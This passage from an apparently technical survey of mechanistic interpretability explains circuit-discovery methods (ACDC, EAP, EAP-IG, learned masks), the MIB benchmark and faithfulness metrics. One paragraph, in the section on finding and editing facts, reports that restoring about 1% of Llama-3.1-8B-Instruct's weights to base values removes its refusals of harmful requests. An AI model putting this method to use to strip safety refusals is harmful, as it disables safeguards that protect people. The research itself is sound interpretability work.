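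*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) distinguishes redundancy between two heads from synergy, in which the two achieve something together that neither achieves alone. In the IOI circuit, synergy was strongest between the Induction and S-Inhibition Heads, and redundancy was strongest between the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads. The redundancy result fits Wang and colleagues' description of Duplicate Token and Induction Heads as different routes to the same information. The paper also describes L10H0, L9H9 and L4H11 as nearly invisible to single patches. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiment, however, these heads ranked tenth, twelfth and seventh out of 144 by NIE, so their visibility depends on the set-up.

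Labels for interactions also need care. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) reports that in AlphaMed-8B, a medical language model, ablating attention heads and parts of the MLPs together had an effect 1.806 smaller than the sum of their separate effects, a shortfall of about 24%. The paper calls this redundancy, on the grounds that the two sets overlap. But in an OR gate, where either part is enough, ablating both does more damage than the sum of the separate ablations. We'd expect a shortfall from an AND gate or a chain, where removing either part already does most of the damage. The paper also acknowledges that the measurement has not been repeated. Publishing the separate and joint effects alongside the label would let readers judge which explanation fits.

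## Searching for the components, and the limits of the search

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by hand, using the results of each experiment to choose the next. A discovery method automates this work by searching a given network for the components responsible for a given behaviour. Statisticians' long-standing procedures for causal discovery, a similar-sounding problem, suit neural networks badly.

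### Inferring a graph from independence

Causal discovery infers from data which variables cause which, and it is most useful when nobody can run an experiment. For example, climate scientists can't warm the Pacific to see how air pressure over the Atlantic changes, a question that Ninad, Wahl and colleagues (2025) use as an example in *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation*. One family of methods uses patterns of independence in the data.

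The PC algorithm, a classic member of this family, starts with a line between every pair of variables. It removes a line if the two variables are independent, or become independent when other variables are held fixed. Suppose rain makes the pavement wet, and wet pavement makes people slip. Rain and slips are correlated, but they are independent among days when the pavement is equally wet. The algorithm therefore removes the line between rain and slips and keeps the other two.

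Conditional independences aren't always enough to determine which way the causal arrows point. The chain from rain to wet pavement to slips implies the same independences as the reverse chain, and *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) describes this ambiguity as a fundamental limitation of inferring causal structure from independences.

The algorithm also relies on the faithfulness assumption, which says that variables are independent only where the causal graph implies it. (This is different from circuit faithfulness.) *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* (2023) gives an example in which the assumption fails. $X$ affects $Y$ with strength $a$, $Y$ affects $Z$ with strength $b$, and $X$ also affects $Z$ directly with strength $c$. If $a = 2$, $b = 3$ and $c = -6$, raising $X$ by 1 raises $Z$ by 6 through $Y$ and lowers it by 6 directly.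 The two effects cancel, so $X$ and $Z$ are uncorrelated and the algorithm wrongly removes the line between them.

Exact cancellation is rare in ordinary data, but near-cancellation causes similar problems. Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Since Faithfulness Fails*, generated 90 artificial datasets with five variables each. They trained neural networks for every possible set of causes and then scored every possible graph, which is feasible only because the graphs are small. With 8,000 samples, this exhaustive method got almost 25% of the edges wrong on average and recovered only 35 of the 90 structures. Datasets with very weak dependences between connected variables needed the most samples.

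### Why a network is an especially bad case

The layers inside a neural network violate the faithfulness assumption much more thoroughly, because each layer's values are fully determined by the layer before. An example is the earlier chain of three functions, whose first two steps are $H_1 = 2X$ and $H_2 = H_1 + 1$.

| X | H₁ | H₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 |

The PC algorithm removes the line between $H_1$ and $H_2$ if they are independent when $X$ is fixed. When $X = 2$, $H_1$ is always 4 and $H_2$ is always 5, so knowing $H_1$ adds no information about $H_2$, and the algorithm removes the line. But the network computes $H_2$ directly from $H_1$, which is why setting $H_1$ to 10 changed $H_2$ to 11. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives the general form of this example and concludes that the PC algorithm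 is unsound when some relationships are deterministic.

More data would not help because, as Asiaee points out, the network has no internal randomness to reveal the connection. Researchers have adapted the algorithms to detect deterministic relationships, but according to *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021), these versions still can't distinguish between graphs that imply the same independences.

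Two other common features of networks cause errors. Heads and neurons often have opposing effects that cancel. A network may also compute whether exactly one of two signals is present. If each signal is present half the time, independently of the other, the result is uncorrelated with either signal alone. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists this case, cancellation and determinism as ways to mislead standard algorithms.

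A network's code specifies every connection in its graph, so researchers don't need to infer the graph. They still have to find out which connections matter for a particular behaviour, and they can investigate this by intervening.

### ACDC: removing edges one at a time

Every component adds its output to the residual stream, where every later component can read it. An edge is a connection from an earlier component to a later one. An attention head reads the stream in three ways, two that determine where it attends and one that supplies what it copies, so researchers usually treat each head as having three separate inputs. Counted this way, GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges.

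Automatic circuit discovery (ACDC), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the most literal way to search them. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit that includes ACDC and its main rivals, describes it as a greedy search:

1. Start with the full network, a measure of the behaviour, and a tolerance for how far the measure may drift.
2. Working backwards from the output, take one edge and replace what passes along it with the value from the corrupted run.
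3. If the measure stays within the tolerance, leave the edge out for the rest of the search. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Continue until no edges are left to test. The surviving edges are the circuit.

ACDC measures real interventions, but it needs up to 32,491 patched runs for each pair of prompts. The tests have to run in sequence because each one depends on which edges ACDC has already removed. The order of the tests can also affect the result. If two edges are redundant, ACDC discards whichever it tests first and keeps the other, so it can miss real causes, as Mueller warned.

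### EAP and EAP-IG: estimating every patch at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these thousands of runs with an estimate. A network's gradient gives the rate at which the output measure $M$ would change if an activation $a$ changed slightly. EAP assumes that this rate stays the same all the way to the corrupted value $a'$, so the estimated effect of the patch is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot (a' - a).$$

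One run on each prompt supplies all the activations, and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, supplies all the gradients. The researcher uses them to score every edge, then keeps the highest-scoring edges.

The estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose an activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the output equals the activation up to a maximum of 1. Patching lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But at 3, a small change in the activation doesn't change the output, so the gradient is 0 and EAP estimates that the edge has no effect.

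EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. In this example, the gradients at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 are 1, 0 and 0. Multiplying their average, one third, by the change of −3 gives −1, the right answer. In a language model, the usual version mixes the clean and corrupted inputs in different proportions and computes a gradient for each mixture. With 30 steps, the setting in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), this takes about 30 times as long as EAP but still far less time than patching every edge.

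Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) introduced EAP-IG in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. They found that its circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than EAP's, even though both methods' circuits shared most of their components with circuits from earlier patching studies. A few missing components can apparently matter a great deal, so running a new circuit is a better test than measuring its overlap with a known one.

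EAP-IG can still do much worse than ACDC. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared them on one task in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's circuits with the same number of edges kept only 2–15%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to produce a faithful circuit. Although limited to a single task, the result shows that a fast estimate can find the right region of a network but be too rough to find a small circuit.

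### Learned masks

A third approach is to train the selection. The researcher gives each component or edge a dial, $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, and replaces its value with a mixture:

$$\alpha \times \text{(its value in this run)} + (1 - \alpha) \times \text{(its value on the corrupted prompt)}.$$

Gradient descent then adjusts the dials, but not the network's weights, to preserve the behaviour with as few dials open as possible. The set of dials is called a mask. Because many components change together, the training can respond to some combinations that patching one component at a time misses.

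Older versions add a penalty for every open dial. The strength of the penalty is hard to choose, and finding a circuit of a different size means training again. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) avoid both problems in *Matryoshka attribution*. Their method, MAttr, picks a random circuit size at each training step and opens the dials of that many components, highest scores first. This produces a single ranking from which a researcher can take a circuit of any size, with each smaller circuit contained in the larger ones. Training older kinds of mask at many sizes took about 50 times as much compute.

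Arora and colleagues also prove that, after one step of a simple form of training, MAttr's scores would on average match a version of integrated gradients. Later steps can correct the errors in this first estimate because they run the network with whole sets of components replaced.

MAttr searches for a set of components that preserves the behaviour when everything outside the set is corrupted. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach with JuntaLearner, which searches for sets whose corruption damages the behaviour most. It starts with large sets, which can include a head together with its backups, and gradually moves to smaller ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, training took 14–16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head separately. On smaller models, training was 2 to 8 times slower than exact patching.

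| Method | Cost of scoring GPT-2 small's edges |
|---|---|
| Exact patching | 32,491 patched runs per pair of prompts |
| ACDC | Up to 32,491 patched runs per pair, in sequence |
| EAP | Two forward passes and one backward pass per pair |
| EAP-IG, 30 steps | About 30 forward and 30 backward passes per pair |
| Learned mask | Often thousands of training steps, each with at least one forward and one backward pass |

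### Where gradient estimates fail

*CircuitKIT* recommends EAP-IG as the default, and many circuit claims now rest on some kind of gradient estimate. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that most of the error in the simplest estimate comes from the way later layers respond, rather than from the patched component itself (for example, the curve of a neuron's activation function). The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimate with the local curvature produced errors of more than 750%, which was worse than no correction.

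Their solution is to measure the curvature of everything downstream. With $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{HVP}} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta.$$

HVP stands for Hessian-vector product, which gives the second term with one extra backward pass and without computing the whole matrix. Suppose the output is $a^3$ and the patch moves $a$ from 1 to 3. The true effect is 27 − 1 = 26. The gradient at the start is 3, so the first-order estimate is 3 × 2 = 6. The second term adds 12, for a total of 18. If we take two steps of size 1 and correct each one, we get 24. The error falls from 8 to 2, in line with the general rule that $K$ steps divide it by about $K^2$.

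Zhang and Wang compared the estimates with exact patching on the five components with the largest true effects. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. The last column is for a compute-intensive form of integrated gradients that treats each head separately.

| Model and task | Gradient only | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Averaged gradient, 10 points |
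|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Too expensive |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | Too expensive |

The correction works very well on some tasks, but on Pythia-410M the patch moves the activation so far that a single correction overshoots and doubles the error. On factual recall, even five steps leave an error of nearly half the range, so a researcher looking for the heads that recall a fact should still run the real patches on the leading candidates.

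In GPT-2 small, head L4H11 ranks 7th by exact patching on the IOI task but 27th by the gradient estimate, which understates its effect by a factor of 4.4. A circuit built from the top 20 heads by gradient estimate would therefore leave it out. The correction moves it up to 12th.

Correcting every head would waste most of the computation, so Zhang and Wang first compute how large the correction would be relative to the original estimate, and treat a high ratio as a warning. In GPT-2 small, correcting only the heads with high ratios gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. The warning is less precise in Pythia-410M. High ratios identified 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. Another 2026 method, Guided-AP, runs exact patches on a few components to learn how the gradient estimates tend to be wrong,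 then adjusts the remaining estimates.

All of these corrections are meant to reproduce the result of patching one component. If that result is misleading because components interact, even a perfect estimate of it will be misleading.

### The MIB leaderboard

Papers that introduce discovery methods tend to test them on different tasks, which makes the methods hard to compare. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, provides a common test. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe its design in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, a report on a competition that used it. The benchmark covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, and tasks that include IOI, arithmetic, and multiple-choice questions about colours and school science. It uses only pairs of model and task in which the model gets at least 75% of answers right. Entrants submit either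 a ranking or nine circuits ranging from 0.1% to 50% of the network, and the organisers score them on prompts entrants never see.

MIB gives each circuit a recovery score based on the logit difference, with 1 for the intact model, and summarises the scores across sizes in two ways:

- The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the recovery curve, so higher is better.
- The *circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better.

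In the 2025 results for IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP had a CPR of 1.20 and EAP-IG had 1.85, while patching every edge exactly had 2.30. A combination of four methods had 2.43. As of September 2026, MAttr ranked first on the official leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry.

A CPR above 1 means that the circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does. This overshoot improves a method's CPR but worsens its CMD. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two 2026 methods on MIB's twelve combinations of model and task, adding up 1 − CMD, so that a perfect method would score 12. JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and MAttr 1.0, which correspond to average CMDs of about 0.24 and 0.92. In the 2025 results, plain EAP-IG averaged about 0.07 and random rankings about 0.72. The comparison between years is loose, because the 2025 circuits were made of edges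 and the 2026 ones of whole components. Still, MAttr clearly leads at finding components that support the right answer, but it isn't clear that either new method beats EAP-IG at matching the full model's behaviour.

### How hard the search can be

None of these methods guarantees the smallest circuit, and there is a mathematical reason. Imagine a network with five hidden units and six prompts. The output is 1 if any unit is active, and the units are active on the following prompts:

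- A on prompts 1, 2 and 3
- B on prompts 4, 5 and 6
- C on prompts 1 and 4
- D on prompts 2 and 5
- E on prompts 3 and 6

The full network outputs 1 on every prompt. A circuit reproduces this if each prompt activates at least one unit in it, so A and B are enough. But suppose a search like ACDC tests the units in alphabetical order. Removing A doesn't change the output, because every prompt that activates A also activates C, D or E, and the same is true of B. The search ends with C, D and E. It can't remove any of them without changing the output, even though A and B would make a smaller circuit.

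Finding the smallest circuit here is the same as finding the fewest groups that together include every item, which is called the set cover problem. Set cover is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every large case efficiently unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied such problems systematically in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024) and found that many versions of the search are intractable for simple networks, some even when an approximate answer would do, although some more modest goals are achievable.

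These results describe the worst case. Trained networks may be easier to search than networks designed to be difficult, but finding a circuit does not show that it is the smallest one.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan's *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers circuit discovery with provable guarantees, and *Certified Circuits* (2026), by Anani and colleagues, offers guarantees of stability. Zhang and Wang describe both as work on provable robustness. ACDC checks only the prompts it runs, whereas a proof of this kind covers every change within a stated range, but none outside it.

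### Recovering planted components

Another way to evaluate a search is to run it on a network whose components of interest are already known. The 2025 MIB results include scores for an InterpBench model, which has a built-in circuit. Random rankings scored 0.44, where higher is better, and one version of EAP-IG did best with 0.81. The version that mixes inputs produced better circuits than plain EAP in the ordinary models, but scored slightly lower on this one, with 0.71 against 0.73. A method that is better at finding a planted circuit therefore isn't always better at finding circuits that reproduce a trained model's behaviour.

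*Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) planted changes instead of a circuit. Asiaee trained a small transformer with 16 heads on a classification task, then moved the relevant tokens to other positions and retrained three of the heads. The search had to identify those three by patching activations from the retrained network into the original. The hardest version included three distractors, copies of the retrained heads with their outputs scaled down to 5%. The distractors' activations therefore changed a lot but had little effect.

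Selecting the heads whose activations had changed most gave an average overlap of 0.48 with the true set, where 1 is a perfect match. Patching gave 0.80. With three heads to find, getting one wrong reduces the overlap to 0.5, so patching would average 0.80 over five networks if it found all three heads in three of them and two of the three in the others. Intervention clearly did better than observation, but patching still made mistakes even with only 16 heads to choose from.

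### One task, several circuits

A discovery method returns a circuit for the prompts it receives, and people then describe it as the circuit for a task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether this description holds in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They first mixed two unrelated tasks, addition and questions about which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit recovered 0.92 of the model's performance on addition but −0.17 on the box questions. The box circuit recovered 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition.

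Given an equal mixture of both kinds of prompt, EAP-IG then returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. Of its edges, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 28% in both. A reader could not tell from the high scores that the circuit combined two mechanisms.

The same might happen within what people regard as one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the number of people or objects, or the subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant, keeping the top 5% of edges, and tested it on the others. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than the sampling noise.

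| Task | Pairs tested | Both directions work | One direction works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. In one of the large failures, a circuit in Qwen2.5-7B for questions about the first object in a list recovered 0.93 of the performance on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

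The total should be interpreted cautiously because three quarters of the pairs come from the box task, and any shortfall larger than the noise counted as a failure. When a transfer works in only one direction, one variant's mechanism may include the other's. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence of different mechanisms, but their circuits still shared many edges, with a median overlap of 0.45, compared with 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions.

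Variation in the prompts doesn't always matter. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits found on one band of inputs did not consistently do better on that band than circuits found on other bands. Researchers therefore have to test whether circuits transfer for each task. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by their EAP-IG scores and then finding a circuit for each group.

### Circuits that unrelated tasks share

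If a circuit explains how a model does addition in particular, removing it should hurt addition more than removing the circuit for some other task would. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this with six tasks and five models of two to four billion parameters. They defined a task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% by attribution score for at least half of the task's prompts. They then set the circuit to zero and measured the loss of accuracy.

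When EAP-IG was used to find the circuits of attention heads and MLPs, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With RelP, a different attribution method, the difference was 5.4 points. Mean ablation led to the same conclusion, so the result wasn't caused by using zero ablation.

The main reason is that the circuits consist largely of the same MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLPs. The choice of method seemed to matter more than the choice of task. EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, but the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23.

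Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 points for EAP-IG and 26.8 for RelP, but they varied from prompt to prompt. The neurons in a task's circuit made up about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical prompt, compared with 89% for the larger components under EAP-IG. In these experiments, neither kind of circuit was both specific to a task and consistent across its prompts.

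The shared components may still be important and worth finding, since a model may well use the same machinery for many tasks. But it would be wrong to describe that machinery as the model's way of doing addition, or to remove it in the hope of affecting only addition.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore score circuits by how much their removal harms the intended task minus the average harm to other tasks. They considered only attention heads, which avoids the shared MLPs. Removing EAP-IG circuits from Qwen3-1.7B seriously harmed the intended task in four of five cases, but the net score was negative in three of the five. JuntaLearner did better, with an average net score of 0.48 across 15 combinations of model and task. This was only slightly above the 0.47 from exact patching of single heads, a careful use of the older method. Choosing the best settings for each task raised JuntaLearner's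 average to 0.54, but that figure is optimistic because the settings were picked by their results.

### Finding a fact and editing it

People often want to locate a behaviour so that they can change it. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of denoising, to find where GPT models recall facts. They then edited weights near those locations to change which facts the models recalled. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that they had found the right locations.

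Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that this inference was unsafe. Causal tracing did not predict which layer was best to edit, and edits could succeed in layers where tracing had found little. Tracing shows that an activation carries useful information during a particular run, whereas an edit works if some change to the weights can produce the new answer, whether or not the model normally uses those weights to recall the fact.

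Asiaee fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter model on three question-answering datasets, then patched activations from the fine-tuned model into the original. On two of the datasets, patching five of the 408 components recovered more than 90% of the improvement in the probability of the reference answer. Most of that improvement came from learning when to stop, so the result gives researchers a location to test but little evidence about where the model stores medical or general knowledge.

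Asiaee then trained small add-on modules in the layers that patching had selected, and compared them with modules of the same total size in random layers. On mathematics problems, the modules in the selected layers did slightly worse than those in random layers, with a loss of 1.310 compared with 1.278. Modules spread across every layer did best, with a loss of 1.227. On the other two datasets, the selected layers did slightly better than random layers, but the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs. A weakness of the test is that Asiaee chose the layers by the scores of their attention heads, although MLPs had the highest scores overall.

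Localisation can help with editing if the search tests the edits themselves. Arora and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its base model, and used MAttr to find the weight changes responsible for refusing harmful requests. At each step, they restored some of the weights to their base-model values and scored the model's new answers. Restoring 1% of the weights was enough to remove refusals, while accuracy on mathematics problems fell only from 81.0% to 79.5%. The model's score for following instructions fell from 74.7% to 71.7% with MAttr's selection, and to 47.5% when a gradient-based method chose the same number of weights.

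## Scoring a whole circuit against the full network

A published circuit is a claim that a set of components together produces a behaviour and that the rest of the network isn't needed. Ranking components one at a time doesn't test this claim, so a researcher has to run the circuit without the rest of the network, or the rest of the network without the circuit, and compare the result with the full model.

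### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their IOI circuit by three criteria, one of which is faithfulness. Let $F(M)$ be the full model's average logit difference, and let $F(C)$ be the average with everything outside the circuit $C$ ablated. A circuit is *faithful* if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. For the IOI circuit, $F(M)$ was 3.56 and the difference was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

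Faithfulness can't reveal a missing duplicate. Suppose a network contains two identical sub-circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and answers correctly if either one works. $C_1$ is perfectly faithful by itself, but it is only half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore also ask whether a circuit is *complete*, meaning that it still matches the model after the same damage to both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, this gap should be small:

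$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|.$$

In the example, take $K = C_1$. Removing it leaves the proposed circuit empty, while the network still gets the answer right through $C_2$.

The whole network is trivially faithful and complete, so there also has to be a penalty for useless parts. A circuit is *minimal* if, for every component $v$ in it, there is some set $K$ of other components whose removal makes $v$ matter:

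$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large.}$$

The set $K$ accounts for redundancy. In the circuit that contains both $C_1$ and $C_2$, removing a piece of $C_1$ has no effect unless $C_2$ is removed first.

Every head in the IOI circuit passed the minimality test, but the threshold was low enough that some passed by changing the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value. Completeness was harder to check because there are too many subsets to test them all. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups, such as all the Name Mover Heads, and found only small gaps. When they built subsets one head at a time to maximize the gap, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete by their own definition, and the faithfulness score alone does not reveal this.

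A simpler circuit without the Backup and Negative Name Mover Heads had a gap of only 0.1 from the full model, so on faithfulness alone it beats the published circuit. Removing whole groups of heads from both the model and the simpler circuit revealed the omission, because the model then did much better.

Later papers use the same words differently. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) puts faithfulness on a scale, with $m(\emptyset)$ for the output measure when everything is ablated:

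$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}.$$

A perfect circuit scores 1. Completeness in that paper is about what remains after ablating the circuit itself, and a perfect circuit scores 0. This is just one of the comparisons that Wang and colleagues require, the one where $K$ is the entire circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues turn the same quantity round and call it *kill*:

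$$\text{kill} = \frac{m(M) - m(M \setminus C)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}.$$

The earlier ablations of GPT-2 small give both scores for the IOI heads. Corrupting the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and corrupting every head lowered it by 3.68, so the kill score is 4.75/3.68 = 1.29. Corrupting only the heads outside the circuit lowered it by 1.44, so the faithfulness score is (3.68 − 1.44)/3.68 = 0.61. This is well below the published 87%, mainly because the published figure used different replacement values and a different formula.

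### Four patching tests

With a clean and a corrupted prompt, a researcher can treat the whole circuit as one component and everything else as the remainder. The researcher copies in one side's activations from one prompt and holds them fixed while running the network on the other prompt. The other side recomputes its activations from the prompt being run and any fixed values it takes as input. Either side can be fixed, and either prompt can supply the fixed values, so there are four tests.

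| Test | Prompt in the run | Fixed | Recomputes | Expected if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Corrupted | Circuit, at clean values | Remainder | The behaviour returns |
| Independence | Clean | Remainder, at corrupted values | Circuit | The behaviour survives |
| Necessity | Clean | Circuit, at corrupted values | Remainder | The behaviour disappears |
| Completeness | Corrupted | Remainder, at clean values | Circuit | The behaviour stays absent |

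(Completeness here is a single patching experiment, not Wang and colleagues' comparison over every subset.)

The sufficiency and independence tests are easy to confuse because both combine a clean circuit with a corrupted remainder. The sufficiency test copies the circuit's values from a clean run, in which the excluded components also worked properly. In the independence test, the circuit computes its own values while receiving corrupted ones from the excluded components. The necessity and completeness tests differ in the same way, but both combine a corrupted circuit with a clean remainder.

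Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list the same four combinations. They note that the sufficiency test lets clean information reach the output through connections outside the circuit, whereas the independence test forces it through the circuit. Four of the seven earlier studies they compare patch the remainder during a clean run, so the faithfulness those studies report is the result of an independence test.

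Three tiny networks show what each test can miss. Each network has two internal nodes, A and B. Every node is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and the behaviour is an output of 1. The proposed circuit contains A and wrongly leaves out B.

| Test | Chain: B feeds A, A feeds the output | Either node is enough | Both nodes are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Pass | Pass | Fail |
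| Independence | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Necessity | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Completeness | Fail | Fail | Pass |

In the chain, setting A to 1 directly restores the behaviour, so A passes the sufficiency test. In the independence test, B is held at 0, so A, which only copies B, is recomputed as 0 and the behaviour is lost. When either node alone is enough, corrupting A leaves the behaviour intact because B still produces it, so A fails the necessity test.

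No single test catches all three omissions, but independence and necessity together do, and so do sufficiency and completeness. Both tests in each pair patch in the same direction, so a researcher who has time only for noising can still catch all three omissions by patching the circuit in one experiment and the rest of the network in another.

### Two subcircuits with the same outputs

In one experiment, researchers applied these tests to a network so small that they could list all its subcircuits. A subcircuit is a subset of the network's neurons and of the connections between them. The network computes "exclusive or", which means it outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several subcircuits gave the right answer on all four possible inputs, and the final comparison was between two of them, numbers 34 and 44.

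Testing on more inputs didn't show which subcircuit was best. With random noise added to the inputs, every subcircuit sometimes disagreed with the full network, and the two best subcircuits still scored about the same. Stretching an input from (0, 1) to (0, 10), where the answer should still be 1, didn't separate them either. When the researchers trained another network without noise, one subcircuit did better on noisy inputs and another did better on stretched inputs.

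Next they changed individual neurons. If a neuron belonged to the subcircuit, they made the same change in the subcircuit and in the full network, and checked whether the two outputs changed together. If it didn't, they changed it only in the full network and expected the output to stay the same.

| Neuron changed | New values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the subcircuit | Normal | 34 follows the network slightly better than 44 |
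| Inside the subcircuit | Extreme | Most subcircuits pass |
| Outside the subcircuit | Normal | Both pass |
| Outside the subcircuit | Extreme | Every subcircuit fails |

The extreme changes inside the subcircuit were probably uninformative because the neurons saturate. These neurons apply the tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Tanh of 3 is already 0.995, and tanh of 30 is 1.000 to three decimal places. Once a large value has pushed the next layer to its limit, the network and almost any part of it will respond in the same way.

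The researchers took the failures in the last row as a sign that the rest of the network can influence a subcircuit. It can, but this is only weak evidence against the subcircuits as explanations of normal behaviour, because a neuron that barely affects the output at its usual values can dominate it at values the network never produces. The failures matter more if the explanation needs to hold after a hardware fault or an edit to another part of the network.

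Finally, the researchers ran the four patching tests. Several subcircuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, the two tests that hold the circuit fixed. Number 34 scored higher than every other subcircuit on both completeness and independence. The chain example shows how this can happen, since a single link passes sufficiency and necessity but fails completeness and independence.

Even then, versions of number 34 with different connections scored the same on all four tests. We'd expect this if the tests patch whole neurons, because all the versions contain the same neurons. The researchers had identified the best set of neurons but not the connections between them, even though they could check every candidate in this network.

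### How the score depends on the ablation

By 2024 it was clear that a faithfulness score reflects the researcher's choices as well as the circuit. Miller and colleagues identify six:

- the size of the units (layers, heads or neurons)
- whether to ablate the units or the connections between them
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one
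- whether to patch the circuit or the remainder

None of the seven earlier studies they compare made exactly the same choices as another.

They then rescored the IOI circuit. The published 87% comes from replacing whole heads with their averages at particular token positions. Replacing connections instead gave much higher scores. With the original token positions, the median was well over 100%, which is awkward because this version of the test is closest to Wang and colleagues' claim. Ablating at every position lowered the scores, as did using values from individual sentences instead of averages. Some combinations scored below 0, which means the circuit favoured the wrong name.

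The score also depends on whether we average the logit differences before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100%. If we compute the percentage for each prompt first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first, which gave the lower figure for their circuit.

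The average in this example also hides errors in both directions. The IOI circuit's scores varied widely between prompts, and a few were in the tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences, and they recommend reporting the worst cases as well.

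The choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct, as it does in a network compiled with Tracr to track the fraction of "x" tokens. One connection from the input to an attention head carries only each token's position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation removes this information and breaks the program, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out. Earlier researchers had tested three discovery methods that used resample ablation, but scored them against the correct circuit for zero ablation, and all three appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the correct circuit for resample ablation, all three were perfect.

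The best circuit for a set of prompts depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain. If the IOI circuit should include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, zero ablation is appropriate. If it should explain only the choice between two names, it is better to replace activations with their averages over similar sentences.

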